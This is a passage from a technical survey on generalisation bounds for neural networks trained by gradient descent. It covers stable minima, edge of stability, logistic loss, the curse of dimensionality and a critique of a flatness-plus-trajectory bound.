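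The training loss at v must also stay above ℓ_min/2 throughout training. Some such condition is unavoidable with noisy labels, since a lower training loss would imply a gap of at least ℓ_min/2. But the condition excludes networks that fit their training data perfectly, including most of those in the previous section. For ReLU networks, the gradient must also be close to that of a smooth function, with an error that vanishes as n grows if the number of passes is fixed.

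The argument depends on the weights continuing to shrink. If their length settles at a positive value, as it can with cross-entropy, the effective steps are proportional to the actual ones and the advantage disappears. When the theorem applies, it bounds the gap at any point SGD reaches, including near a spurious minimum, but it bounds the excess risk only if the training loss falls to ℓ_min in time.

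### Minima that a large step size allows

A constant step size rules out some minima. Near a minimum, in a direction with curvature c, gradient descent with step size α multiplies the distance to the minimum by |1 − αc| at each step. This distance does not grow if c is at most 2/α. For α = 0.1 the limit is 20, so gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum where the curvature in any direction exceeds 20.

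According to *Flatland* (2026), experiments show that the largest curvature during training often settles close to 2/α, where α is the step size, while the loss keeps falling unevenly. This regime is called the edge of stability. It is unclear in general whether a given step size leads to it, or how early.

In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the limit to bound the roughness of the trained function. Their network has one input and one hidden layer of any width. Its output is made of straight segments, and a unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a changes the slope by |aw| at the point where two segments meet. They measure roughness as the sum of these changes, ∫|f''(x)|dx.

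The one-unit network from an earlier section shows why roughness requires curvature. Its largest curvature at a minimum is a^2 + w^2, which is at least 2|aw|. We can raise this curvature by rescaling the weights, but we cannot lower it below 2|aw|. For a whole network with squared loss, Qiao and colleagues prove that the largest curvature is at least

1 + 2∫|f''(x)|g(x)dx − 2X√(2R_S),

where the inputs lie between −X and X, with X ≥ 1. The integral comes from the gradient products in the Hessian, and the term with R_S limits the effect of the prediction errors. At a minimum where gradient descent can remain, it follows that

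∫|f''(x)|g(x)dx ≤ 1/α − 1/2 + X√(2R_S).

The weight g(x) reflects how many examples a kink at x affects. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, g(x) is 0.14 at x = 0 and 0.00017 at x = 0.9. For the same curvature, a kink at x = 0.9 can therefore be about 800 times larger than one at x = 0.

This excludes perfect fits to noisy labels unless the step size α is tiny. Suppose n inputs are equally spaced and their labels contain independent noise of standard deviation σ. Neighbouring labels differ by about σ over a distance of order 1/n, so a function through all of them has slopes of order σn and a total roughness of order σn^2. Gradient descent can remain at such a fit only if α is at most of order 1/(σn^2), or about 10^(−8) for σ = 1 and n = 10,000.

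Away from the extreme inputs, Qiao and colleagues prove that the generalisation gap is at most of order n^(−2/5). A set of functions with limited roughness contains about exp(ε^(−1/2)) functions that differ by more than ε. Covering them all costs a sampling error of order ε^(−1/4)/√n, and this equals ε when ε = n^(−2/5). If the training error is also no larger than that of the true function, the mean squared error against the true function at the training inputs is of order n^(−4/5). Kernel methods cannot do better than n^(−3/4) in the worst case, so stable minima beat the kernel regime here. At n = 10,000, ignoring constants, the two rates are 0.0006 and 0.001. (Qiao and colleagues give n^(−2/3) as the limit for kernel methods, but smoothing splines, which are a kernel method, reach n^(−3/4).)

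Among the results for particular algorithms, this one is most similar to the theorem of Yi and colleagues. It covers every local minimum with curvature of at most 2/α, including spurious ones, and does not require the minima to be isolated. But it does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a point with low training error.

### Logistic loss

Classifiers usually train with logistic loss or cross-entropy, and a flat minimum of either can overfit. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−yf(x))), and its curvature as a function of the output f falls roughly like e^(−|f|), so confident predictions flatten the empirical risk. For any n labels, Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, construct a network that fits them with outputs G and −G, and at which the largest curvature of the empirical risk is of order (n^2 G + 1)e^(−G).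 For n = 10,000 and G = 30, that is about 0.0003, ignoring constants. No reasonable step size would exclude this fit, even if all the labels were random.

They recover a guarantee in the region where the true function is uncertain, meaning that the log-odds of the two classes are not too large. At a log-odds of 1.5, which is a probability of 82%, the logistic loss still has curvature 0.15. If the network is about as uncertain there as the true function, low curvature of the empirical risk again limits roughness. They therefore need conditions that keep the network close to the truth in the first place. One version requires that:

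- the outputs of the network and the true log-odds stay within some bound B
- the length of the parameter vector grows at most like n^(1−a) for some a > 0
- the true function has limited roughness
- the network's training loss on the region is no higher than that of the true function.

With high probability, the excess risk, averaged over the training inputs with fresh labels, is then of order n^(−2/5) on an interval that approaches the span of the uncertain region as n grows. The condition on the parameters alone implies that the excess risk tends to zero, perhaps very slowly, and the limit on curvature improves the rate. Like the result for squared loss, this one holds for any network width and any point with low enough curvature, whether or not it is a global minimum.

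The rate for logistic loss can probably be improved, although Qiao and Wang call it near-optimal. When the log-odds are bounded, the logistic excess risk is within constant factors of the squared error, for which a rate of n^(−4/5) is achievable.

The present bound gives little information at moderate sample sizes. With B = 1, inputs between −1 and 1, α = 0.5 and 99% confidence, it is 0.11 times a constant that depends on the interval at n = 10,000. Under the same conditions, always predicting equal odds has an excess risk of at most 0.11.

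Qiao and Wang trained a network with 400 hidden units on 80 to 400 points, using constant step sizes between 0.01 and 1. Gradient descent did not converge to the overfitting solutions, especially on the larger samples, and larger step sizes gave smoother functions. However, they do not prove that gradient descent meets their conditions.

### Many inputs

The limit on roughness is weak near the edges of the data. With one input, these regions are easy to exclude, but in high dimensions they can contain most of the data. For example, a ball of radius 1 has 19% of its volume outside radius 0.9 in two dimensions, 65% in ten and more than 99.99% in 100.

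In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) study squared loss and inputs spread evenly over such a ball in p dimensions. They prove that the largest generalisation gap over all networks with one hidden layer and curvature of at most 2/α is at most of order n^(−1/(2p+2)) and, for some distributions of the labels, at least of order n^(−2/(p+1)). Networks trained with weight decay have a gap of order n^(−1/4) in any dimension. The table compares these rates at n = 10,000, leaving out constants that can depend on p.

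| Number of inputs p | Stable minima, lower bound | Stable minima, upper bound | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.22 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.1 |

Halving the lower bound with ten inputs takes about 45 times as many examples, compared with 16 times as many for the weight-decay bound.

The lower bound uses ReLU units that are active only on a small cap at the surface of the ball. Such a unit affects few training examples, so it can have large weights without adding much curvature. In high dimensions, the ball has room for exponentially many separate caps, and a network can combine them into a function that fits the sample but is wrong elsewhere.

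Gradient descent finds such solutions in practice. Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with ten inputs. With a step size of α = 0.9 and no weight decay, the largest curvature oscillated around 2/α, or about 2.2, and each unit was active on at most 10% of the data. The mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, all the units stayed active and the error was 0.055.

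A smaller experiment varied the number of inputs from one to five. Without weight decay, the error with five inputs fell only as n^(−0.1), but with weight decay the error fell faster than 1/√n for every number of inputs.

The result concerns data that fill a ball evenly. Images and text do not, so it does not show that flat minima predict badly on them. For other distributions, the weight that limits roughness depends on the geometry of the data and is harder to calculate. Liang and colleagues leave that problem and deeper networks to future work. The theory of stable minima does not yet give an informative bound for a large network in use.

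### A trajectory term and a flatness term

A bound can depend on the curvature that SGD finds, rather than on a curvature limit fixed in advance. In *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning*, Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025) add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each trained parameter, but only in the proof.

The gap then has two parts. The flatness term is the change in expected loss that the noise causes, which is of order σ^2 times the trace of the Hessian. The trajectory term measures how easily one could tell from the noisy parameters that one training example had changed. For a loss bounded by c_0 and example gradients that differ from their mean by at most c_1, their bound on this term after T steps of constant size α is at most

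c_0 c_1 α√(2T)/(nσ).

More noise hides the changed example better but increases the flatness term. If T and the trace stay fixed as n grows, the best choice is σ = n^(−1/3), which makes both terms of order n^(−2/3). Wang and Mao had obtained a rate of (nb)^(−1/3) in 2022 for batches of b examples.

However, the number of steps T usually grows with the sample size n. With a fixed batch size and a fixed number of passes, T is proportional to n. The best choice of σ then gives only a rate of n^(−1/3), unless the step size also shrinks.

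The explicit bound also fails on a loss with two basins. An example is (w^2 − 1)^2/4 − zw, where z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, modified for |w| > 1.5 to keep its absolute value at most 3. Each batch is the whole sample, so SGD is ordinary gradient descent, and training starts at w = 0 with α = 0.1. It ends at the minimum that ERM would pick, so the expected gap is again about 0.8/√n. At n = 10^12, 200 steps are enough to reach the basin on nearly every sample, and the gap is about 8 × 10^(−7). With c_0 = 3, c_1 = 1 and σ = 10^(−4), the bound's two terms add up to only about 8 × 10^(−8).

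The proof adds the direct effect of the changed example at each step but wrongly assumes that the existing difference between the two runs does not grow. Near the hump at w = 0, each step multiplies that difference by 1.1, as in the nonconvex stability bound of Hardt and colleagues. In earlier bounds of this type, the noise accumulates from step to step, which makes the flatness term grow during training. Xiong and colleagues instead add fresh noise to the exact parameters at each step, which keeps the flatness term small but does not account for the growing difference between the runs.

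They also evaluated their bound for a small network on MNIST and for AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR10. The bound stayed nearly level during training and followed the shape of the measured gap more closely than the earlier bound, which rose steadily. But they set the constant for the spread of the loss to 1 instead of estimating it, so the plotted values would not be guarantees for these networks even if the proof were correct.
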